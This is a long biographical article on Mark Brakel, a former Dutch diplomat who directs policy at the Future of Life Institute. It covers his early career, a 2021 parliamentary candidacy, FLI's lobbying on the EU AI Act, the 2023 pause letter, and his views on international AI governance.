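# Mark Brakel: from Dutch diplomat to policy director of the Future of Life Institute

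## Education, the Dutch foreign service and a run for parliament

Mark Brakel is a former Dutch diplomat who directs global policy work at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). His team advises governments on how to handle increasingly capable AI. He has briefed the European Parliament, the Defence Committee of the German Bundestag and the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Governments are still writing their first rules for the most capable AI systems, and FLI is one of the richer groups trying to influence those rules.

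Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a scholar at Tufts University. They wanted to help make powerful new technologies beneficial and keep them from causing catastrophes. FLI focuses mainly on AI but also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It makes research grants, runs public campaigns and lobbies in Washington, in Brussels and at the UN. It has its headquarters in Campbell, California, and offices in Washington, Brussels and London. Elon Musk gave the $10 million that started its research programme in 2015, but most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network. FLI's endowment that year was $665.8 million.

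The public record of Brakel's life before FLI consists mostly of three short biographies, none of which includes a year for anything he did in that period. The fullest is AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*, an undated speaker page from a Berlin conference. The page dates from 2024 at the earliest, because his subject there was the EU's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose AI models. *Mark Brakel* from the Future of Life Institute, his employer, is shorter and also undated. SCAI's *Mark Brakel* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, is dated 26 April 2025. All three were therefore written some time after his early career, and their accounts of it differ slightly.

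### Education

The sources agree on his degrees. Brakel has a bachelor's in Philosophy, Politics and Economics from the University of Oxford, a course that has long been a common route into British politics and the civil service. His master's is from the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) at Johns Hopkins University, an American graduate school that trains many future diplomats. AIDAQ lists the subject of his master's as international relations.

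Brakel probably studied at Oxford, then at SAIS, and then joined the Dutch government. But some people return for a master's after a few years in a ministry, and because of the missing years, the three biographies don't rule out that order.

Only AIDAQ mentions that he is a former Fulbright Fellow. Fulbright is the US government's exchange programme, and it usually funds foreign graduates to study or do research in the United States. A Dutch student at SAIS would be a typical recipient, so the fellowship may well have paid for his master's. This is a guess, since AIDAQ mentions the award in a separate sentence and doesn't name a host university.

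The Future of Life Institute also lists his languages as Dutch, English, Arabic and some French. He may have learned Arabic before his Iraq posting or because of it. None of the three biographies mentions early writing, student journalism or student politics. A dated article from Oxford or SAIS would do more to establish the chronology than all three biographies together.

### The Hague and Iraq

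Brakel then worked for the Dutch government, at home and in Iraq. AIDAQ describes him as a diplomat with postings in The Hague and at the Dutch embassy in Iraq. The Future of Life Institute says he worked in the Dutch diplomatic service but mentions only the embassy posting. SCAI describes him as a "policy advisor with the Dutch government" and a diplomat in Iraq.

These descriptions most likely refer to the same career. Dutch diplomats alternate between desk jobs at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in The Hague and postings abroad, and "policy advisor" is a normal description of the desk job. But nearly every other Dutch ministry also has its head office in The Hague, and all of them employ policy advisors. If SCAI's wording is more precise, Brakel may have started in a different part of government and become a diplomat only for Iraq. The biographies do not establish which is true, what rank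 he held, or which policies he advised on.

His work in Iraq is slightly better documented. AIDAQ says he helped develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis. It doesn't name the programme, but the obvious candidate is Orange Corners Baghdad.

According to Orange Corners, the Baghdad programme is an initiative of the Dutch embassy there, and KAPITA, an Iraqi business company, runs it. It is an incubator, which helps people turn a business idea into a working company. Each six-month round has room for 20 young entrepreneurs, men and women, who get training, masterclasses and help developing their businesses. Paying for it fit Dutch policy, because entrepreneurship is one of the Netherlands' economic priorities in Iraq, along with agriculture and water.

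By its fifth anniversary the programme had graduated its tenth cohort, according to an undated Orange Corners post. If every cohort had its full 20 entrepreneurs, that would make about 200. My Startup World's *Netherlands launches 2.6 million euro fund to support young Iraqi entrepreneurs* covers the second phase of the Orange Corners Innovation Fund in Baghdad, which offers young founders direct financial support, technical expertise and access to networks. Iraq Venture Partners, an investment firm, manages that phase. These figures don't show how many of the new companies survived, which one would want to know before calling the programme a success.

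Orange Corners is probably the programme that AIDAQ had in mind, but this is an inference. The sponsor, the country and the intended participants are all the same. *Economic development*, on the Dutch government's website for its missions abroad, Netherlands and You, also uses Orange Corners as its example of Dutch support for Iraq's private sector. But embassies often fund several small projects at once, and no known account of Orange Corners mentions Brakel. My Startup World names several people who attended the signing for the fund's second phase, including the embassy's chargé d'affaires, but not Brakel. This is only weak evidence against the match, since he could easily have left Iraq by then.

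Even if the match is right, "contributed to the development" could equally mean that he helped to design the programme before it opened or that he helped to expand it later, so the programme doesn't help much in dating his time in Baghdad.

### The 2021 candidacy

AIDAQ also reports that Brakel ran for the Dutch parliament in a national election. The other two biographies omit this, and AIDAQ gives neither the party nor the year. The election must have been for the Tweede Kamer, the 150-seat lower house, because Dutch voters do not elect the upper house directly.

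Kiesraad's *Overzicht definitieve kandidatenlijsten* (2021), the Dutch electoral council's overview of the final candidate lists for the election of 17 March 2021, lists "Brakel, M.J. (Mark)" of Rotterdam as number 26 of 50 for GroenLinks, a green left-wing party. This is probably the FLI director, since the name and type of election match and Rotterdam is a short train ride from The Hague. But no known source connects the two. The electoral council gives only a name, initials and a town, and none of the three biographies mentions GroenLinks. AIDAQ's sentence could equally describe a candidacy in another year or for another party. The details about GroenLinks that follow apply to the FLI director only if he is the man on the list.

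In GroenLinks' congress newspaper, *Het Groene Golf Congres Congreskrant* (2020), the party's selection committee explained how it had chosen the candidates for that list. Applications were open from 11 May to 28 June 2020, and 140 people applied. The committee rejected 64 based on their letters, interviewed 82 and called 30 back for a second interview. (The numbers don't quite add up, since 140 minus 64 is 76, not 82.) The party board had asked for a team with a mix of ages, regions and ethnic backgrounds, and with both experienced members of parliament and newcomers. The committee was pleased with the field but admitted that not all of the new talent had ended up in a place with a real chance of a seat.

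Party members then decided the order of the list in a referendum. More than 7,000 voted, according to *Het Groene Golf Congres Dagkrant* (2021), GroenLinks' paper for its congress of 23 January 2021. Some members complained that turnout was low and objected that the electronic ballot had a built-in option to endorse the committee's draft order. The board answered that only 1,000 to 2,000 people had taken part before 2016, when the congress itself still settled the list.

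What was 26th place worth? A Dutch voter picks one candidate from one party's list, and that vote counts first of all for the party. The official result is in the government gazette, in Staatscourant's *Model P 22-1 Proces-verbaal van de verkiezingsuitslag van de Tweede Kamer* (2021), and the arithmetic goes like this:

- Officials divide all valid votes by the number of seats to get the price of one full seat: 10,422,852 / 150 ≈ 69,486.
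- GroenLinks had 537,308 votes, or about 7.7 times that price, which gave it seven full seats.
- Rounding down in this way left 11 seats over in the whole chamber. These go out one at a time, each to the party that would have the highest average number of votes per seat with one seat more. GroenLinks would have had 537,308 / 8 ≈ 67,164, enough for the fourth of the 11.

The party won eight seats, and the Mark Brakel listed at number 26 was not elected. A party's seats go to its candidates in list order, except that candidates with more than a quarter of the votes needed for a full seat, a threshold of about 17,371 personal votes in this election, move ahead of the others.

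Brakel, number 26 on the GroenLinks list, was never likely to win a seat. The party went into the election with 14 seats, the best result in its history, and repeating that would still have left him twelve places short. Winning 26 seats would have taken roughly 1.8 million votes. D66, the second-largest party that year, won 24 seats with about 1.57 million. According to Simon Otjes (2021), in *Did the Dutch Elections Go Wrong for Groenlinks?*, GroenLinks lost almost half its seats after four years in opposition.

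In theory, he could have entered parliament in two other ways. He could have won a seat through personal votes, but would have needed more than 17,000 people to choose him over the party's better-known candidates. He could also have taken a seat that fell vacant between elections, since these pass to the next candidate on the list, but 17 people stood between eighth place and his.

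## Joining the Future of Life Institute and lobbying on the EU AI Act

Brakel joined FLI in May 2021, a month after the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act. *FLI March 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), dated 7 April, was still advertising for a Director of European Policy to lead FLI's European work on AI and autonomous weapons. Gilgallon's *FLI May 2021 Newsletter*, dated 31 May, doesn't mention an appointment. The month comes from later sources, which agree. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site retelling a Politico profile of FLI from November 2022, gives May 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from January 2022, Brakel and his colleague Risto Uuk date the start of FLI's Brussels work to "May last year". In *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, a November 2023 episode of FLI's podcast, Brakel said he had joined two and a half years earlier.

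NEWS.am reports that Brakel chose AI policy because work in the area could be effective and too few people were doing it. This second-hand sentence is the only known account of his reasons, and Politico's wording may have been different. AI was certainly a change of subject for him. According to his biography for the 2022 session, he had studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis and worked on Middle East policy in The Hague, so his policy job there was most likely at the foreign ministry after all.

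### A small office in Brussels

In January 2022 FLI's European team consisted of Brakel and Uuk, and by November it had three members. Uuk studied in Tallinn and at the London School of Economics and had done research on trustworthy AI for the Commission. He began as a policy researcher and now heads FLI's EU policy and research. He also studies systemic risks from AI at KU Leuven and writes a widely read newsletter on the AI Act, according to The Creative Process' *AI & The Future of Life with Risto Uuk*. Tekla Emborg is FLI's EU policy researcher and previously worked for a Danish law firm, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Tekla Emborg*.

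The team dealt mainly with the EU institutions on the AI Act. It also approached national governments, including Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, because they negotiate EU laws in the Council and take turns chairing it. AIDAQ gives no date or subject for Brakel's briefing to the European Parliament.

Most of the visible work was in writing. The first paper on the draft law was the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, dated 4 August 2021, and a Utrecht reading note on it credits Brakel with FLI's feedback to the Commission. FLI also built a website on the Act with an explorer for the text and a compliance checker. Officials and companies could use it whatever they thought of FLI's positions, and it may have earned more goodwill than the papers did, though this is a guess.

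FLI is on the EU Transparency Register, where lobby groups declare their staff and spending on EU work. FLI's *Finances* reports that the institute spent $46.2 million worldwide in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.0 million on staff. The accounts don't list European spending separately, so they don't show how much the Brussels lobbying cost.

### The gap in the Commission's draft

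The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, and left nearly everything else alone. This works for a program with one job but works badly for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many different products, because the company that builds such a model needn't declare any particular purpose.

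Brakel later illustrated the consequence with a hospital that builds a chatbot for its patients on GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI. Because the hospital chose the purpose, it would be responsible for whatever the chatbot outputs, even if it didn't understand what it had bought. OpenAI, which trained the model and is in a much better position to examine it, would largely escape responsibility. In a November 2022 brief, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, similarly complained that small firms could end up with the burden while some of the world's biggest companies were relieved of responsibility for harms from their own technology.

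FLI had raised the problem early. Its requests in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (Eryk, 2021) included a complete risk assessment of each AI system instead of a classification by a single use. For example, the draft would regulate an AI that assesses students, but not the same AI when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials. In August 2022, the Future of Life Institute (2022) added that one flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to everything that other companies build on it. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system, which could have appeared in news articles, chatbots and schoolbooks.

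The other early campaign was about manipulation. The draft banned manipulative AI only if it used "subliminal" methods, and Brakel thought this would create loopholes. By late 2022, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the Act, was also pushing for a broader ban. The ban in the final law also covers purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. That is much closer to what FLI wanted, but no known source shows that FLI persuaded Tudorache.

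### Council, Parliament and the late resistance

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), with Uuk as its contact, recommended wording for the Act's definitions and for Articles 4a, 4b and 4c. The French government, which chaired the Council that spring, was circulating a draft with those article numbers at about the same time, so FLI may have been commenting on it. The Council's text of December 2022 also put its rules for general-purpose AI under those three numbers, but this doesn't establish that FLI influenced it.

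The Council's text would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. But it left the details to a later act by the Commission, and companies could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in their instructions. Brakel's known comments from these months are more general. "We've seen plane crashes because an autopilot couldn't be overruled," he told Politico, according to NEWS.am. He expected such failures to do more harm as systems became more powerful.

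OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council finished its position. Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023 and went further than the Council, writing duties for makers of "foundation models", large models that others build on, directly into the law. Many others besides FLI wanted this kind of rule. More than 50 people and institutions, many of them from AI ethics, signed a brief against leaving general-purpose AI out of the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*.

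The following month, Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, gave the fullest statement of what Brakel himself wanted. They welcomed the duties Parliament had proposed but asked negotiators to apply them to all general-purpose AI. If only foundation models had to comply, they argued, a company could avoid the extra requirements by temporarily barring European firms from building on its model. They classified GPT-4 as a foundation model but not Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, because they believed Anthropic sold it only directly. They also wanted an outside body to assess these systems, and makers to run "know your customer" checks, asking what each business customer is doing with the model and cutting off access if the use is dangerous.

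In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. FLI responded in its undated *Protect the EU AI Act* that exempting these models would be "a dangerous misstep" and that voluntary codes were a weak substitute for law. An opinion piece in Euronews (2023) called self-regulation a "ridiculous proposal".

Nothing is known of what Brakel said about the three governments' plan. The podcast that the Future of Life Institute published on 17 November was recorded two weeks earlier, on the second morning of the UK's AI summit. In it he blamed the delays and exemptions mostly on lobbyists for the major American companies. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* made much the same charge. American lobbying can't be the whole explanation, since the most serious threat to the rules came from three European governments.

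### What the final law contains

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and share information about it with companies that build on it. If a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, its maker must also evaluate it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce the risks.

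The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. To get a feel for the number:

- A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would need 10^25 / 10^15 = 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years.
- Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

So the threshold applies to large companies and almost no one else. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its scientific advisers recommend doing so (Fortune, 2025).

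The main requests of July 2023 compare with the result as follows:

| Request by Brakel and Uuk | Final law |
|---|---|
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | Basic duties for all, heavier ones for systemic risk |
| Rules in the law itself, not in later Commission acts | Main duties in the law, details in a Code of Practice |
| No escape by forbidding high-risk uses | Duties on models apply whatever uses the maker forbids |
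| Assessment by an outside body | Makers evaluate their own models |
| "Know your customer" checks | No such duty |
| A new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI won the principle it argued for but lost most of the mechanisms it proposed. The split into two levels is a smaller defeat than it looks, because Brakel and Uuk objected to a split based on how a company sold its model. This one is based on the amount of computing, which stays the same however the model is sold.

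On the podcast, Brakel stopped short of saying that FLI had caused any of this. He said that responsibility at the source was "something we've spoken up about" and that the Act now reflected it. Politico went further in 2022, according to NEWS.am, reporting that FLI had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called the team pragmatic and competent, if sometimes too worried about technology. This is good evidence that people in Brussels listened to FLI, but it predates the final deal by a year, and several other groups were asking for the same thing.

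### Objections to the rules

One objection was that the rules would hold back European firms, which were already behind. Brakel and Uuk replied that leadership in AI depends on computing power, data and talent, not regulation. London had more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam together, and OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the whole United Kingdom. They also cited aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation while passenger traffic grew 5% a year.

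The aviation figures show that strict rules and growth can coexist. But airlines were a mature industry by 1998, unlike AI in 2023. An opponent of the Act could use the London example just as well, since London is outside the EU.

Gus Docker, who hosts the podcast, raised the related worry that regulations are hard to get rid of, so a mistake could last for decades. Brakel agreed, but thought it even harder to revisit a law that had missed something big. He said people should tolerate some delay given a substantial risk of extinction, an argument that depends heavily on how large one thinks that risk is. He also expected narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to deliver most of AI's benefits without falling under the strictest rules.

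Technology companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever deploys AI. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023) describes them as asking for the rules not to apply to the originator of the technology. Their position has some merit, because a hospital using AI knows its patients better than OpenAI does. Brakel and Uuk proposed sharing the duties, with makers monitoring their customers and customers reporting problems back. Makers would then learn a good deal about their customers' plans. Brakel and Uuk's draft forbade makers to gain information that raised competition concerns, but that sounds hard to enforce.

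Stability AI warned in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that Parliament's text could stifle work on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Brakel and Uuk's definition explicitly included open-source software. Asked on the podcast whether regulation would protect the biggest companies from competition, Brakel called this a legitimate concern and compared AI to medicine. Licensing has concentrated that industry and people can no longer sell homemade potions as cures, but society accepts this because the products are safer. The final law exempts open models from some paperwork unless they carry systemic risk.

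### Criticism of FLI's money and influence

Politico's profile also discussed FLI's backers. Musk, its best-known patron, was then in trouble with regulators over Twitter. FLI also had ties to effective altruism, a movement popular among technology billionaires that tries to work out how to do the most good. Brakel and Uuk held their 2022 session on the movement's forum, though that doesn't show that either belongs to it.

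FLI now says that it takes no money from Big Tech, governments or any AI company, including Musk's, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. It also says that donors don't influence its positions, with the exception of Tallinn, who has given money and sits on the five-member board that checks whether those positions fit FLI's mission. FLI says he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

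Others object to FLI's concern with future catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of such risks made present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small while the EU was negotiating the Act. Brakel and Uuk had already rejected the choice between present and future harms in their 2022 session. FLI had backed a statement on bias and discrimination by European Digital Rights, a network of civil-liberties groups. On the podcast Brakel also spoke at length about the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a biased algorithm helped put families on a fraud list and the state made them repay years of benefits at once.

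According to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, has blamed some of its faults on "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT. The article mentions FLI's pause letter alongside his comments. That criticism may be fair to the letter, but it is less fair to FLI's work on general-purpose AI, which began well before ChatGPT.

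The debate has since shifted to the people who apply the law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is increasingly influential there.

### The Code of Practice and enforcement

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to show makers of general-purpose models how to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the law by following the Code. The Code differs from the voluntary codes that FLI opposed in 2023 because companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

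*Coded for Privileged Access*, a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation based on insider interviews and lobby papers, reports that Big Tech successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code. There is no known record of what Brakel said about the Code at the Berlin conference. By then he was directing FLI's policy work worldwide, and Uuk signed the European papers.

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In April 2026, FLI commented on the procedures for inspecting models and punishing companies in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). The EU has reached a provisional agreement to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, according to a sidebar in Biometric Update's *Threat of AI taking over hasn’t gone anywhere*. The agreement lends some support to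 Brakel's view that lawmakers can loosen rules later if they turn out too strict.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. On the podcast in 2023 Brakel had asked for audits by an independent third party, with fixed measures and punishment for companies that fail. The Commission can now punish companies, but the law still doesn't require every general-purpose model to pass an outside audit before release.

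## Directing policy worldwide

Brakel became Director of Policy between early 2022 and March 2023. On 31 January 2022, he and Uuk were still introducing themselves as FLI's two-person EU team. On 31 March 2023, Akhil (2023) called him Director of Policy in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

His European job had already covered autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act, and his new one also covered work in Washington and at the UN. In February 2024 the World AI Cannes Festival programme described him as leading FLI's policy and advocacy work in the EU and the US and at the UN.

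By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Brakel as its Global Director of Policy. SCAI still used the shorter title in April 2025, which suggests it changed after that, but conferences often print old biographies. His work probably changed less than his title, because he was already responsible for three of the places that matter most to AI policy.

Some of that work is ordinary diplomacy. In October 2023, for example, he attended a round table at the British Embassy in Washington, where British diplomats told American agencies what they wanted from the UK's upcoming AI summit. FLI also adapts its message to whoever is in office. It presented its recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan as a way to protect the presidency from a loss of control over AI.

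FLI's founders handle much of the contact at the highest level. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, is a professor of physics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus, according to the OECD's *Anthony Aguirre*. Max Tegmark, the president, took part in the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held in 2023. Jaan Tallinn joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI the same year.

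*Jared Brown*, an undated page from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists Brown as FLI's Director of U.S. and International Policy. That title overlaps with Brakel's, so Brakel may have taken over the international half of Brown's job, but this is a guess.

Mark Allworthy, an FLI adviser for the Middle East, works with governments there on AI governance and international cooperation, according to FLI's *Mark Allworthy*. He previously advised the defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates and was the founding director of the Bahrain office of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a security think tank.

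### The pause letter

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted governments to use the time to set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, and make companies liable for the harm their systems cause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A few early signatures were fake. FLI explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the letter had leaked before publication and that people had maliciously added names before FLI could check them.

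Tegmark was the letter's main spokesman, and Brakel had a smaller role. Politico interviewed Brakel that March about the race between AI developers, AI hype, autonomous weapons and the EU AI Act, according to Akhil. Six months later he gave another interview for the letter's anniversary, and in February 2024 he spoke in a debate in Cannes called "Should we slow down research on AI?".

One practical problem with the letter was that a lab that paused alone would fall behind, so every lab had to stop at once, and nobody had the power to make them. Mollman (2023) reported in Fortune that week that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wouldn't commit to the idea. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who used to work at Google, pointed out in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had published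 few details of how it built the model, which made the limit even harder to define. FLI had doubts too, and in the newsletter that announced the letter, it asked readers how likely it was that labs under commercial and geopolitical pressure would pause.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in November 2023, Brakel supported limits on the computing power developers may use to train a model, including an absolute cap. Such limits are much easier to check than one defined as "more powerful than GPT-4". But he said most governments didn't yet know who had large amounts of computing power in their own country, so they would have to start by finding out.

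Mitchell also objected that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". FLI had cited a well-known paper of hers in support of the letter. She and her co-authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, then accused FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype" in a published response, BusinessWorld reported. They thought visions of an AI utopia or apocalypse distracted people from holding the builders of today's systems accountable.

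FLI could reply that its case for the pause included present harms such as bias, disinformation, theft of intellectual property and damage to the labour market. This is true but doesn't answer Mitchell very well, because a pause on bigger models would have left the existing ones in use. Brakel gave a better reply on the podcast. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies share the results of safety tests on their most advanced models and also dealt with AI in housing, hiring and education. To Brakel, this ended the "endless ethics versus safety debate", because one set of rules could cover both. The letter had some of that breadth too, since besides the pause it called for watermarking, audits and liability for harm caused by AI, all of which could apply to existing systems.

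Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later fell out with it, also drew suspicion. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that FLI wasn't trying to take away OpenAI's lead.

No lab paused. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop, and that they were in a "race to the bottom". Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers were by then adopting AI even faster.

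Politicians reacted more than the companies did. In April 2023, leading members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the letter and called for a global AI summit, according to *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?* by the German think tank SNV. The UK held such a summit that November. Brakel said that if you had predicted this to him in February, he would have "laughed you out of the room". He gave the letter only part of the credit, because he thought policymakers also took the risks more seriously after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google and Bengio began to speak out more clearly.

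### Summits, binding rules and China

The views below come from the same podcast, which is Brakel's fullest first-hand statement on international governance. He recorded it on 2 November 2023, the second day of the UK summit at Bletchley Park. The AI policy videos he regularly posts on LinkedIn are a better source for his current views.

Brakel was pleased with the summit. The 28 countries there had issued a statement on the potentially catastrophic risks of AI, which he called a milestone, and the US had announced its own AI Safety Institute. FLI had recommended in September that the next summit take place within six months, and South Korea had agreed to host it. But he warned that none of this created "enforcement agencies or hard law", and he wanted the next summits to aim for binding international agreements.

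Many companies at the summit preferred what they called responsible scaling, in which a developer decides in advance which dangerous abilities would make it hold back a model or add safeguards. Brakel thought such commitments were helpful, since they show lawmakers what a rule could look like, but far too narrow. They didn't require a company to register its models and didn't settle who pays if a model causes massive harm. He also thought companies had good reason to want binding rules. Even a developer that cares about safety has to make a profit, so it can't be much more careful than its rivals unless the law makes them careful too.

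Gus Docker, the host, raised the usual objection that responsible scaling might be the most that was politically possible. Brakel replied that it was the wrong time to be pragmatic because politics was moving so fast. His optimism was understandable that week, but it was a risky basis for a strategy because political attention can disappear as quickly as it arrives.

His favourite rule was a modest legal requirement that companies identify and publish the risks of their products. He said Facebook had known that its news feed harmed the mental health of young women and girls but never told the public. A company that has to publish such risks will work harder to reduce them, if only to avoid embarrassment. He admitted that a company's lawyers would hate the rule, since what it published could become evidence in court.

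He also defended vague laws. He argued that a very precise law would miss the next risk because AI changes so quickly, and that most people follow the spirit of a rule without a judge having to interpret it. The second argument is less convincing for companies with large legal departments, though it may be right about most people. Mitchell's question about GPT-4 shows what happens when a limit is unclear.

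Brakel firmly supported talking with China. FLI had "strongly recommended" that the UK invite the Chinese government. Until a few days before the summit, China was invited only to the first day, but it was eventually allowed to attend the smaller and more important second day too. Brakel argued that everyone is at risk if people misuse AI or lose control of it, so governments that disagree about most of AI policy can still cooperate on those dangers. He wanted to avoid the US and China each gathering allies around their own rules. He thought Britain had been a useful host because the two would not have shared a stage in Washington or Beijing.

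He told Docker he was no expert on China and knew far less about its AI policy than about Europe's, but noted that China had already passed binding rules and the EU was about to, which left the US as the outlier. The executive order only partly changed that. It gave most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no enforcement power, so he wanted Congress to pass a law.

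### Who should build the most powerful systems

Brakel thought the world needed new institutions to build advanced AI under public oversight, agree on what the risks are, and enforce rules. He liked CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together, as a model for building AI, though an AI version wouldn't have to be in one place. He was "not too excited" about the common proposal to seek agreement on risks through a copy of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. He thought it would be too slow, and industry had made climate science look much more disputed than it was.

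Enforcement was the hardest problem. Brakel proposed starting with the few countries whose AI work poses the most danger to everyone else, rather than waiting for all 193 UN members.

Starting with a small club of AI powers is sensible if time is short, but it fits awkwardly with Brakel's views on consent. Docker asked him whether it was ethical to develop such a transformative technology without the consent of most people alive. Brakel didn't think people had a right to be consulted about every invention, and gave the wheel as an example, but he thought that developers whose technology carried a risk of extinction had a duty to get a go-ahead from other people first. He compared AI to nuclear weapons, since a war between great powers could bring a nuclear winter on countries that never had a say. A small club would leave most countries in much the same position, at least at first. Brakel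 hoped the club would expand over time, and admitted that no structure would consult everyone properly.

Docker also asked about a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a crash programme by one government to build it safely before any company does. Brakel joked that he would rather call it Apollo, since the Manhattan Project led to a bomb. He preferred a joint project of several countries to giving one state or one president all the control. Docker objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all started with safety in mind and may only have sped up the race. Brakel proposed giving the public project a de facto monopoly, with a hard limit on computing power for everyone else.

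Docker pointed out that such a limit might not last, because chips keep improving and a gaming PC may one day be able to train a model as good as GPT-4. Brakel agreed that the limit would be temporary but thought it could buy time to pass laws and educate policymakers. He gave the example of ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. ASML used to sell to anyone who would pay, until the American, Japanese and Dutch governments agreed to restrict those sales. Because a few companies control the key steps in making advanced chips, a handful of governments can have a large effect.

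Brakel had less to propose on open models, which he called possibly the toughest question in AI governance. He thought some models shouldn't spread, just as American nuclear physicists aren't free to publish how to build a bomb. But he expected that most of the models people worry about losing would face no restrictions.

FLI has since gone further than the pause letter. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until the technology is reliably safe and controllable and has public support, according to AFP's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The pause would have ended after a set period, but the ban has no fixed end date. The ban is the institute's position; Brakel's 2023 podcast remarks about an absolute cap and a public go-ahead were similar, but he didn't call for a ban there.

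### Singapore and the campaigns of 2026

SCAI lists Brakel as a contributor to the Singapore Conference on AI of 26 April 2025 but doesn't specify what he contributed. The conference brought researchers and officials together to discuss AI safety research, which suited his view that rival countries can cooperate on safety even when they agree on little else. It resulted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them once they are in use.

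His role in FLI's 2026 campaigns is less clear. FLI is one of the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. The others include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, a much broader alliance than the researchers and technology figures who led the pause letter. FLI lists the declaration under communications and futures work, and the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index under policy and research, so Brakel's team is more likely to have worked on the index.

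Global governance is the subject closest to Brakel's own field. FLI opened an online hub on it in the summer of 2026 and now campaigns for an international agreement to share the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

### Autonomous weapons

AIDAQ doesn't date Brakel's briefings to the UN expert group in Geneva and the Bundestag's Defence Committee or report what he argued. He most likely made the same case as on the podcast, where he discussed these weapons at length.

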